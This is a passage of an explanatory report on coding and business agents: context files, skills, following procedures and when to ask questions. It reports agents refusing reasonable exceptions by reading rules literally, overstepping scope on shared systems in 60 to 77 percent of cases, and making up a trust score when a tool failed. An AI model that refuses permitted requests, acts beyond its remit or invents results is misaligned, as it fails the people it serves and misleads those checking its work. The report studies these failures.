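Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23 percent, and the developers' files raised it by about 19 percent. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to do more work. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more files. The extra reading was probably not the main expense, since the length of a file made no clear difference to the cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell from 47 to 37 cents on their own benchmark, with no significant change in its success.

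Many files included an overview of the repository, but agents with a context file did not reach the relevant code any sooner, apparently because the overviews repeated what the agents could already read. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation from the repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test because of the expense.

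### What the test could not see

Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write a detailed description of each task. The model could see the project's accepted solution, but they told it not to reveal the solution and to specify the expected behavior precisely, including the exact wording of any messages.

This gave the agents much of what a newcomer would have to learn from colleagues. It is like telling the purchasing agent that the spending report is due by noon on Thursday, then testing whether the office's context file helps it meet the deadline.

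A side experiment suggests how much this information helped. Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench task descriptions in the same way and ran two models on them without context files. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57 to 71 percent and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30 to 47 percent. These gains are several times larger than the average gain from the developers' files, but the comparison is loose because the tasks were different and the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the answers.

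The scoring also left out much of what context files are for. An agent that ignored a project's naming rules or put code in the wrong place could still pass every test. Maintainers in METR's study rejected some passing patches for reasons like these. The ETH Zurich study might have found a larger benefit if maintainers had judged the patches, but the published results don't show whether it would have.

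The repositories were also public, and each task involved only one of them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes large organizations where work crosses many repositories with different owners and access rights, and warns against assuming that public benchmark results carry over.

### A smaller test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times with no context, three times with the whole context file always loaded, and three times with topic pages it could open when needed.

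Claude Code solved 53 percent of its tasks without context, and 56 percent with either the whole file or the topic pages. Codex solved 59 percent without context, 57 percent with the whole file and 53 percent with the topic pages. None of these differences was significant, but the study was small, with 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri calculates that the study would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40 percent of the time, and that a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks.

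Khatri's examination of the failures is more informative. He looked at attempts that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, such as the ability to wire a check correctly, rather than facts about the project. This is convincing for most of his examples, but in one, the software was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, and the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri calls this a choice of design pattern, but choosing between two workable designs can require local knowledge that the project's context file omits.

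The clearest benefit came from a warning in one project's context file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by about 23 percent, from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it rests on a handful of tasks, so it needs a proper test. Still, it fits the expectation that a context file helps when it tells an agent something it can't easily discover for itself.

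Voria and colleagues report that Lulla and colleagues found in 2026 that agents finished 28.6 percent faster and used 16.6 percent fewer tokens when a project had an AGENTS.md file. This seems to contradict the higher costs found at ETH Zurich. The results may differ because a file saves work when it contains a shortcut but adds work when it asks for more testing, so the average depends on which files and tasks the researchers picked.

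### Skills written by experts and by agents

Skills have done much better in tests than context files. Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science, and paired each with skills written by people. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software with and without the skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved by 4 to 26 percentage points.

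Part of this gain comes from task selection. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark overstates how much a typical skill would help on a typical task. The skills also contain general expertise not tied to any one workplace, such as how to process a certain scientific signal. The results show that written procedures can help an agent that doesn't already know them. The improvement was smallest in mathematics and software engineering, where models had learned more in training.

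Compact and standard-length skills raised success by 19 to 21.5 points, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, success was lower with skills than without, often because a skill prescribed a more complicated procedure than the agent would otherwise have used.

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own skills before starting, in the three combinations of model and software where both came from the same developer. Success was 8 to 11.5 points lower than when the same agents had no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently.

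Automatically written skills can work if a system also improves them. In a later experiment on the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7 percent with skills that a program had optimized automatically, against 56.4 percent with human-written skills, 45.5 percent with none and 42.9 percent with skills that the agent wrote unaided. This kind of optimization requires a way to tell whether the agent did well. The hospital can run tests on software, but it has no similar way to check that an email won't alarm the surgical wards.

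Agents can also struggle to choose the right skill. This was rarely the main problem in *SkillsBench*, because the agent had only the skills meant for its task. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same human-written skills helped substantially less when the agent had to decide which ones to load, and less still when the researchers mixed in irrelevant ones. A company with hundreds of skills would be closer to this last case.

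The newest models in *SkillsBench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the experiments by Gloaguen, Khatri and McMillan used no newer ones. Developers have since released more capable models, which may need less written help. The results so far show no clear trend. In the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 without skills and gained less from them (8 points, compared with 11). But GPT-5.5 did better than both without skills and gained 16 points. Even a more capable model can't work out from the code that a spreadsheet in the finance office reads the "ward_code" column.

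### Do agents follow what is in the file?

In the ETH Zurich study, agents used the tools their files named, but the evidence from everyday development is more mixed. Voria and colleagues had a language model write a small program to check each instruction, then ran these programs on changes that agents had made to real projects. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents always followed 54 percent and never followed 37 percent. Apart from a category with only four instructions, agents complied least with instructions about the development process, averaging 34 percent.

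These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and only 71 percent of the checking programs that Voria and colleagues inspected worked correctly. Some accepted only the exact example given in the file, which made agents look less obedient than they were, while others counted a lack of evidence as compliance. Many instructions, such as running a certain check before finishing, also leave no trace in the finished code.

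McMillan found that the length of a context file made no detectable difference to whether an agent followed a trivial rule in it, although developers often suppose that agents lose track of rules in long files. The rule was to begin every function, or small unit of code, with a particular comment. McMillan padded the file to between 25 and 500 lines and ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. The position of the rule and a contradictory instruction in a second file also made no detectable difference.

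Compliance did fall within a session. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds that it would add the comment by about 5.6 percent. At that steady rate, an agent that began at 95 percent compliance would be at about 89 percent after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven and varied between tasks, and McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis.

McMillan's experiment varied the amount of text around one rule, so it didn't test how well an agent obeys many rules at once. He cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer and the instructions more complex. Even if each rule is as easy to follow as before, more rules mean more chances to miss one. If an agent follows each of 24 rules in 98 percent of sessions, and its misses are independent, it will follow all 24 in 62 percent of sessions.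 At 95 percent per rule, it will do so in 29 percent.

Compliance also depends on the kind of instruction. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examined projects that had published rules for contributions written with AI. Without being prompted, agents opened the file containing these rules in only 3.5 percent of 347 runs. Agents generally complied when the researchers told them to add a step, such as disclosing that AI had written the code, but none of the four agents reliably withdrew its work when a rule required it.

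### What belongs in a file

These findings suggest that a fact should meet four conditions before it goes into a file that every session loads.

A context file should contain local information, because a model has already learned most general advice in training. A line telling the agent to write readable code, for example, takes up space and adds one more instruction to follow.

A context file should contain information the agent is unlikely to find on its own. That rules out the folder overview, which did not help in the ETH Zurich study. But an agent may never look for a document it could easily find, as with the contribution rules that agents seldom opened, so a one-line pointer to such a document can be worth including.

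Facts in a context file should also be stable. Agents use the tools that a file names, so they will probably keep using an old tool after the team has switched. A context file full of changing details would need constant revision, as XCON did.

Finally, the agent should need the information often. A procedure for the yearly audit belongs in a skill, and a rule about one part of the code belongs in that folder's own file. A rarely needed fact is still worth including if it prevents a serious mistake, though an automatic check is safer than a written instruction. For example, the hospital's team could write a test that fails whenever somebody renames the "ward_code" column.

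By these standards, the hospital's six-line file should keep only the warnings about the slow tests, the column and Thursday mornings. The team could then check whether each warning changes what the agent does, for example by counting full test runs before and after adding it. This is easier than measuring overall success, since few teams have the 120 or more comparable tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference.

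### When a file pays for itself

Suppose the hospital's software team gives its agent 200 tasks a month, and a senior developer spends four hours writing a context file and an hour a month keeping it current. In the ETH Zurich study, developer-written context files raised the average cost of a task with Sonnet 4.5 from $1.15 to $1.30. The same increase would add $360 a year to the hospital's bill (2,400 tasks × $0.15). At $100 an hour, the developer's 16 hours would cost $1,600, so the file would cost $1,960 in its first year.

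If each mistake the file prevents saves 15 minutes of correction, worth $25, the file has to prevent a mistake in about 3.3 percent of tasks, or 79 a year, to pay for itself. If it raised success by only the 2.4 percentage points found at ETH Zurich, it would prevent about 58 a year and lose money.

Suppose that one task in ten touches the "ward_code" column, and that without the warning the agent would rename it in half of those tasks. The one-line warning would then prevent 120 mistakes, worth $3,000. If the agent would make the mistake only three times a year, but each one took a developer a full day to repair, the line would save $2,400 and still cover the cost of the file. These numbers are invented apart from the model costs, but the result depends much more on the senior developer's time and on a few important facts than on the price of running the model.

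Bakal calls the time that senior engineers spend correcting such agents an "institutional knowledge tax". He infers from how agents fail that this work falls to senior staff, but he does not measure the hours they spend. In the hospital example, the senior developer's time makes up more than 80 percent of the cost, while the 15 minutes saved may be a junior colleague's.

A context file replaces repeated corrections with a few hours of writing and upkeep, but the same people still have to do the work. Generated files did worst in the ETH Zurich study because a model reading the repository can write down only what the repository already contains. Unless agents can pick up the missing facts from experience, someone who knows them has to write them down. That person can limit the work by adding a line only when the agent or a new colleague makes a mistake that reading the code could not have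 prevented.

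## What happens when an agent follows the written procedure to the letter?

Most organizations already have standard operating procedures they can give an agent, with step-by-step instructions for recurring tasks such as approving an expense or refunding a customer. An agent that follows a procedure exactly may still do the job badly in cases the procedure doesn't fit, where experienced staff would depart from it.

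### Work as imagined and work as done

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, what managers and procedure writers assume will happen, from work-as-done, what people actually do. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) he argues that the two always differ because no procedure writer can foresee every missing part, absent colleague or competing demand. Staff make small adjustments to cope, and according to Hollnagel these adjustments are why work usually goes well and occasionally why it goes wrong.

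Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes the same gap in organizations generally. Management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Conventions guide much of what people do beyond those rules. These are patterns of behavior that a group expects of its members because those patterns have solved coordination problems before.

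The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She watched people at Xerox use a photocopier with a computerized help system. Its designers had given it a plan for each job, and it interpreted whatever users did as steps in that plan. When users misunderstood an instruction, the system often couldn't detect this and went on to the next one. Suchman concluded that plans help people decide what to do but don't determine their actions. For example, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids but then respond to the current once she is in the water.

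Julian Orr, also at Xerox, studied the technicians who repaired the company's copiers, and John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid built on his findings in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991). They retell a case in which a machine's error codes did not match its behavior and the manual did not help. The technician and a specialist swapped stories about other faulty machines until they found an explanation. Brown and Duguid argue that the manuals gave directions without the understanding behind them, so technicians had little to reason from when they met a new fault.

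In a work-to-rule protest, staff obey every regulation exactly and do nothing more. The political scientist James Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how Parisian taxi drivers could bring the city's traffic to a standstill by following the traffic code to the letter. Drivers' judgment about when to bend the code must therefore normally help keep traffic moving. The protest exaggerates the importance of this judgment a little, because protesters also withhold goodwill and may choose the slowest reading of a rule.

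### A carton of split gloves

Suppose the firm that sells the hospital its surgical gloves has a one-line refund policy: customers can return unopened cartons within 30 days for a full refund. The carton must be unopened because the firm cannot resell opened sterile gloves. A ward opens a carton and finds the gloves have split along the seams.

An experienced clerk at the firm gives the refund, since the ward could not have found the defect without opening the carton. All the clerks make this exception, though nobody has added it to the policy. The clerk also asks for the batch number and tells the ward to keep the gloves so the quality team can examine them. If a customer reports more than ten defective cartons, the clerk passes the case to a supervisor, because the firm may have to recall the batch.

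An agent that follows the procedure literally refuses because the carton is open. An agent that improvises recognizes that a refusal would be absurd, but it doesn't know where the clerks' exception ends.

| Request | Experienced clerk | Literal agent | Improvising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opened carton of split gloves | Refunds it, records the batch, asks the ward to keep the gloves | Refuses | Refunds it and tells the ward to throw the gloves away |
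| An opened carton in a size the clinic ordered by mistake | Refuses | Refuses | Refunds it to be helpful |
| Forty opened cartons of split gloves | Alerts the supervisor to a possible recall | Refuses | Refunds all forty and closes the case |

The two agents make opposite errors because neither knows why the rule exists or how far the clerks depart from it. If the firm only tells the literal agent to be more flexible, that agent will probably start making the other's mistakes. Adding the exception to the instructions, with its reason and limits, would correct both. An agent that recognized the gap in its knowledge could also ask a clerk.

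### Strict about bans, loose about gaps

When researchers show language models a clear rule and a reasonable exception, the models tend to err by following the rule literally. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 303 people in the United States and 13 models from four developers on ten scenarios, each with a rule and six degrees of violation. In one scenario, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, and the policy accepts only shirts in their original condition. The models mostly refused the return, while 72.7 percent of the people would accept it.

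People also considered how serious the violation was. When the rule was a maximum delivery distance, 90.6 percent refused to deliver 15 miles beyond it, but 59.6 percent agreed to deliver 0.01 miles beyond it. The models usually refused whatever the distance.

Prompting the models to apply an ethical theory hardly helped, because they used the theory to justify their refusals. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, worked better. GPT-4o's refusal rates initially differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on only 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. Explanations should help because they show how far an exception extends. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came closer to people after training on answers alone (16.2 points) than on answers with explanations (21.9), so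 the benefit may depend on the model.

The participants were members of the public, and clerks who are accountable for refunds might be stricter. The models also had to reply yes or no, so they could not offer a replacement or consult a supervisor. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

When instructions are vague, agents often go too far instead. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents that run software systems were given incomplete instructions and overstepped the intended scope at rates of 60 to 77 percent on shared systems, such as those that control deployment and network traffic. An agent at the same company could therefore refuse a torn shirt and, in a case no rule covers, change something nobody asked it to touch.

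### How well agents follow procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Amazon, tests whether agents can carry out business procedures such as registering a patient or classifying dangerous goods. Two types of agent, both running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly completed 27 and 48 percent of more than 1,800 tasks. In some runs, when the tool that calculates a user's trust score failed, an agent made up a number between 0 and 100.

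A larger version with 2,411 tasks appeared the next year. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent, Claude 4 Opus with an agent that alternates reasoning and tool use, averaged 72.4 percent. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3 percent with the same type of agent. The best scores on individual procedures ranged from under 60 percent for checks on business customers to 100 percent for patient intake. The researchers tested no models released in 2026.

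Much of the apparent progress must have come from changes to the tasks and the agent software rather than from better models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself rose from 27 percent with one type of agent and 48 percent with the other to about 65 percent with both. The perfect score for patient intake is also doubtful. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that the simulated registration tool returns the correct result whatever the agent enters, and that the scoring program does not check the entries.

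An agent can also reach the right result through the wrong process. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and scored the result and the process separately. In one task, a customer reports a payment error by phone, and the bank must tell her that it needs written confirmation and where to send it. An agent that files the dispute without giving this notice reaches the right result but fails on process.

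Of 840 runs, 69.3 percent reached the right result, but only 13.8 percent also followed the required process. GLM-5.1, the best of the seven models tested, did both in 21.7 percent of its runs. Another language model judged whether runs met many of the process requirements, but overly harsh judging probably doesn't explain the low scores. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with about 95 percent of the failures the judge had reported, though the team had used the same runs to improve the judge. Stronger models already existed and may do better.

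These results seem to conflict with the torn shirt case, where models obeyed the rule too strictly. The difference may be that a ban is easier to apply than a duty. The rule about original condition bears directly on the customer's request, while a completed dispute form gives no sign that the notice is missing. An experienced clerk would often do the reverse. She would bend the rule about the shirt, which protects the company's stock, but would not skip the notice, which the law requires, even though the wording of the two rules doesn't show which one can be bent.

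### Tests where the procedure is at fault

The best-known tests of policy-following are tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task in tau2-bench requires the agent either to refuse a request that violates the policy or to carry out a permitted one correctly. This design works only if the policy determines the right action in every case.

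An agent can follow the written policy and still be marked wrong. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies places where the policy doesn't cover a case or contradicts itself, so a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, agents disagree about whether a passenger who cannot change a flight may upgrade the cabin first and then change it. The benchmark accepts one answer and counts the others as errors. Such gaps lowered scores on the airline tasks but not on the retail tasks. *J-tau* (2026) reports that, after revisions, tau-bench still contains some tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer.

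SOP-Bench deliberately includes ambiguous conditions, irrelevant details and tools that resemble the right one. But its makers checked that each task had one correct answer consistent with the procedure, so the clerk who refunds the split gloves would fail. An agent therefore has to interpret a confusing document but never has to recognize that a clear instruction is wrong.

*PolicyBank* (2026) comes closer to the clerk's problem because it deals with policies that are incomplete, inaccurate or too strict. In one of its tasks, an office chair arrives broken and the customer wants the same model as a replacement. Read literally, the exchange rule requires a different product option, and the task tests whether the agent allows the same one anyway. The researchers had to decide what the policy's owner intended, which is easy for a broken chair. In a real office, experienced staff would have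 to supply the intended answers, and none of these benchmarks scores agents against what a particular organization's staff do.

### The case for a literal agent

A company might prefer an agent that follows the procedure literally, because customers with the same request get the same answer, however charming or angry they are, and an auditor can compare each decision with the written procedure. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better when an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

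Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to get this predictability while keeping some judgment. Ordinary software runs the procedure as a fixed diagram of steps and conditions, and a language model works only inside selected steps, such as analyzing a customer's request. An operator can then see which path a case took. Most of the team work for the company that makes the software, so their argument needs independent testing.

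A literal agent can also expose bad procedures. When a clerk refunds split gloves against policy and doesn't report it, the manager responsible for the policy is less likely to notice that it is wrong. After an agent refuses refunds to twenty wards, somebody will probably rewrite the policy.

This last argument is the weakest, because the wards are harmed before the firm learns of the fault. Some will change suppliers without complaining, so the manager may never learn why they left. The firm could also find the same fault more easily by asking a clerk.

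Predictability is a better reason, but it depends on a complete procedure. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* points out that when the procedure doesn't cover a case, one model passes it to a person and another goes ahead. A company that replaces its model may therefore change how these cases are handled without editing the procedure. Fixed software has limits too, because it guarantees only the steps it controls. In CXBench, the software normally sent a form only after the customer had confirmed it. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 send forms itself and excluded the checks on sending from the score, it got both result and process right in 18.3 percent of runs, compared with 20.8 percent under software control. The difference could easily be chance, so controlling that one step did little to improve the others.

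The glove supplier could use fixed software for rules that have no legitimate exceptions, such as a limit on payment size. A literal agent is a reasonable choice for the rest of the policy if it sends its refusals to a clerk who can overrule them. The manager would also learn from each overruled refusal where the policy is wrong.

### Finding the gap before deployment

The easiest check is to read the procedure for what it omits. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a patient registration procedure from a Texas health center that tells staff to verify insurance twice but doesn't explain how to do it or why they must do it twice. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, use a language model to look for such omissions. It checks whether a procedure makes clear when to start, what information is needed, what the steps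 and decisions are, what the result should look like and what to do when something goes wrong.

One example from Nakayama and colleagues is an expense procedure with a $250 threshold, which leaves open whether an expense of exactly $250 needs approval. A 21-line version of this procedure omitted about 15 topics, including who approves a request when the usual manager is away. Nakayama and colleagues store such details separately so that they aren't lost when the company revises the procedure. In a test with eight sample workflows and one model, the stored details covered 79.5 percent of the new gaps that revisions created. However, a developer supplied the missing details, so they may not match what people in any real company do.

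Reading the procedure also can't uncover a rule that is clear but wrong. The glove supplier's policy is clear about opened cartons, so a checklist would probably pass it. The manager could instead borrow from the work-to-rule and ask the clerks which line of the procedure they would obey if they wanted to bring the office to a halt. Clerks who wouldn't think to mention the exception for split gloves might remember it when they imagine refusing every opened carton.

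The most thorough check is to run the agent on past cases without letting it act, and compare its decisions with the clerks'. Each disagreement points to an unwritten exception, a clerk's mistake or an error by the agent. The sample has to be large enough to include rare cases. If one return in a hundred involves split gloves, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

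The records may include a refund but not the clerk's reason for giving it, so someone should ask the clerks about the cases where they departed from the procedure. That person should know the reasons for the rules, because some departures are dangerous shortcuts that the firm should stop rather than copy into the agent's instructions.

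## When should a newcomer or an agent ask instead of guess?

An agent will meet cases that nobody covered, however carefully the firm checks its procedures beforehand. It can then ask somebody or act on its best guess. New employees face the same choice, and they often find things out without asking directly.

### How newcomers find things out

Miller and Jablin (1991), in *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, proposed a model of how newcomers look for information and which tactics they use. A later experiment, *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry*, identified five tactics. Suppose the purchasing officer wants to know whether the wards' "urgent" orders really have to go out the same day:

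- Overt question: she asks her supervisor.
- Indirect question: she remarks that the wards send a lot of urgent orders, and waits for a reaction.
- Third party: she asks another buyer instead of the supervisor.
- Testing: she leaves an urgent order until the next morning to see whether anybody complains.
- Observing: she watches what the other buyers do with theirs.

In the experiment, the choice of tactic varied with the kind of information, who had it, the social risk of seeking it and the newcomer's department.

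In *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, Morrison (1993) surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking and other information mainly by watching. This makes sense if asking how to fill in a form is less awkward than asking whose opinion counts.

Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings described this trade-off in 1983 for people who want feedback on their own work. Asking takes effort and may be embarrassing. Watching avoids the embarrassment, but the observer has to interpret what she sees and may get it wrong. Bauer and colleagues found that newcomers who seek more information tend to be somewhat clearer about their roles, so reluctance to ask may hold newcomers back.

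The embarrassment may also be smaller than people expect. In experiments published in 2015, Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer found that people rated a partner who asked for their advice as more competent than one who didn't, provided the task was difficult. Given the accusations about Gino's other work, which she denies, the finding needs independent replication. It is also weak evidence of how people judge a newcomer who asks something everybody else in the office knows.

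### Who pays for a question

Asking a question can make the asker look ignorant, interrupt the person who answers, and delay the work. For a new employee, looking ignorant often matters most. An agent has no career to protect, but if it asks about obvious things, staff may trust it less and the buyer responsible for it may look careless.

When an agent asks a question, it interrupts only the person asked. The agent can work on other orders while it waits for an answer, so the delay affects whoever needs the result, such as a ward waiting for supplies.

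Embarrassment stops a newcomer from asking some questions, which may harm her but spares her colleagues the interruptions. Nothing comparable restrains an agent. Fifty copies of the purchasing agent could send the same nurse the same question in one morning, and none of them would notice her irritation. The hospital therefore has to decide how much weight the agent should give to interrupting staff, and include that in its instructions.

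### Working out whether to ask

Suppose Ward 6 emails the purchasing agent asking for "the usual kits". The ward took standard kits in 17 of its last 20 orders and large kits in the other three.

1. Estimate the chance that the best guess is wrong. If the agent orders standard kits, the past orders suggest a 15 percent chance of error.
2. Estimate the cost of the error. Returning the wrong kits and sending the right ones would cost $200.
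3. Multiply the two. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.15 × $200 = $30.
4. Estimate the cost of the question. A nurse needs about ten minutes to read it, answer it and get back to her work, which costs $10.
5. Compare. Guessing costs more than asking, so the agent should ask.

In general, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from asking. It should guess only if *p* is below *c* ÷ *L*, which is 5 percent here. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

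| Circumstances | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $30 | $10 | Ask |
| The supplier accepts cancellations until noon, so correcting an error costs $10 | 0.15 × $10 = $1.50 | $10 | Order, and tell the nurse what is coming |
| The supplier takes nothing back, so an error costs $800 | 0.15 × $800 = $120 | $10 | Ask |
| A clerk catches three errors in four, at $20 each | 0.15 × (0.75 × $20 + 0.25 × $200) = $9.75 | $10 | About even |
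| The agent sends five questions in one message | $30 | $3.60 | Ask |
| The agent saves the answer and uses it for 30 orders | 30 × $30 = $900 | $10 | Ask |

In the row on batching, the $10 cost of a question is assumed to be $8 for the interruption and $2 for the answer. Five questions in one message then cost $18 instead of $50. To save that money, the agent must either think of all five at the start or hold back the early ones until it has the rest, which delays the work.

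Saving the answer makes the largest difference. Even if the chance of error were only 1 percent, guessing on all 30 orders would cost $60. The agent needs a saved note, which should include a date because the answer is good only until the ward changes its usual kit.

The rule also assumes that the answer is correct. If the nurse on duty is right only 90 percent of the time, asking lowers the chance of error from 15 to 10 percent. That saves $10, which is what the question costs.

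In this example, the chance of error comes from the order history, but often the agent has to judge it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a prompt that requires the model to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model must ask. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) similarly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The distinction is useful because the nurse can tell the agent which kit she wants, but not whether it will fill in the form correctly.

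However, a single threshold doesn't change with the stakes. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent that correctly rated its uncertainty at 0.15 would order the kits without asking, even if the supplier didn't accept returns and the expected loss was $120.

### What agents do when a task leaves something out

To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers usually remove details from a complete task and let the agent question a simulated user who still has them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o both to shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and to play the user, who answered from the full description. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, every model solved more problems than it did from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent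 of its own.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made questions optional and mixed complete descriptions with shortened ones. In one version of the instructions they merely allowed questions, and in another they told the agent that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often four of the six models made each kind of mistake.

| Model | Failed to ask about a shortened task (questions allowed) | Failed to ask about a shortened task (questions urged) | Asked about a complete task (questions allowed) | Asked about a complete task (questions urged) |
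|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |

When urged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder didn't change. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both asked fewer needless questions and missed fewer necessary ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked only at the first three turns, so they counted an agent that asked later as silent. The Claude Sonnet models also asked better questions, because they read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

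Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume*, assigned finding missing information and writing code to separate agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4 percent of vague versions of the SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent. The multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

An agent may realize that something is missing and still not ask about the right thing. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the questions a programmer would need to ask, and 80 complete ones. Agents could ask up to five questions per task. Left to decide for itself, GPT-5.5 asked only 15 percent of the needed questions, though 59 percent of the questions it asked were needed. Edwards and Schuster's approach raised the share of needed questions asked to just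 20 percent.

Fang and colleagues' own method has the model generate many candidate questions. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different results. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37 percent of the needed questions, and half of the questions it asked were needed. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

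The same check would work in an office. If the purchasing agent drafts the order under each possible answer and the drafts are identical, a wrong guess does no harm and the agent doesn't need to ask.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs from Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it chooses to stop, then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every acceptance test on 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 63 percent for Claude Opus 5.

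Li and colleagues tested how much asking questions helped two of the lower-scoring models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks without asking questions, 49 percent when it asked, and 75 percent when it received all the requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5, 39 and 71 percent. Asking therefore closed more than half of the gap between working without questions and having all the requirements. Both models still failed at least a quarter of the tasks with complete requirements, so better questions would not have prevented every failure.

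An answer doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Li and colleagues tested the agents, the nine models still gave wrong answers about 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The agents' instructions explicitly required them to clarify the important details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

### When an answer comes too late

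The value of an answer can fall while the agent works. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), if the missing fact has affected a share *C* of the agent's actions so far, learning it now is worth at most 1 − *C* of its value at the start. If 60 percent of the agent's steps rested on a wrong assumption, the answer keeps at most 40 percent of its original value.

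In over 6,000 runs on 84 tasks with missing information, Gulati and colleagues tested how the timing of the missing fact affects an agent's success. They supplied the fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of steps and measured the chance of at least one success in three attempts. On one set of tool-use tasks, that chance was 80 percent for agents that knew the true goal from the start and 40 percent for agents that never learned it. It was 78 percent for agents that learned the goal after 10 percent of the expected steps and 50 percent for those that learned it after 30 percent. Learning it after 70 percent did not help.

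Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. On a set of coding tasks, rules and limits were still useful at the 90 percent mark, where the chance of success was 68 percent with them and 56 percent without. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some groups contained as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

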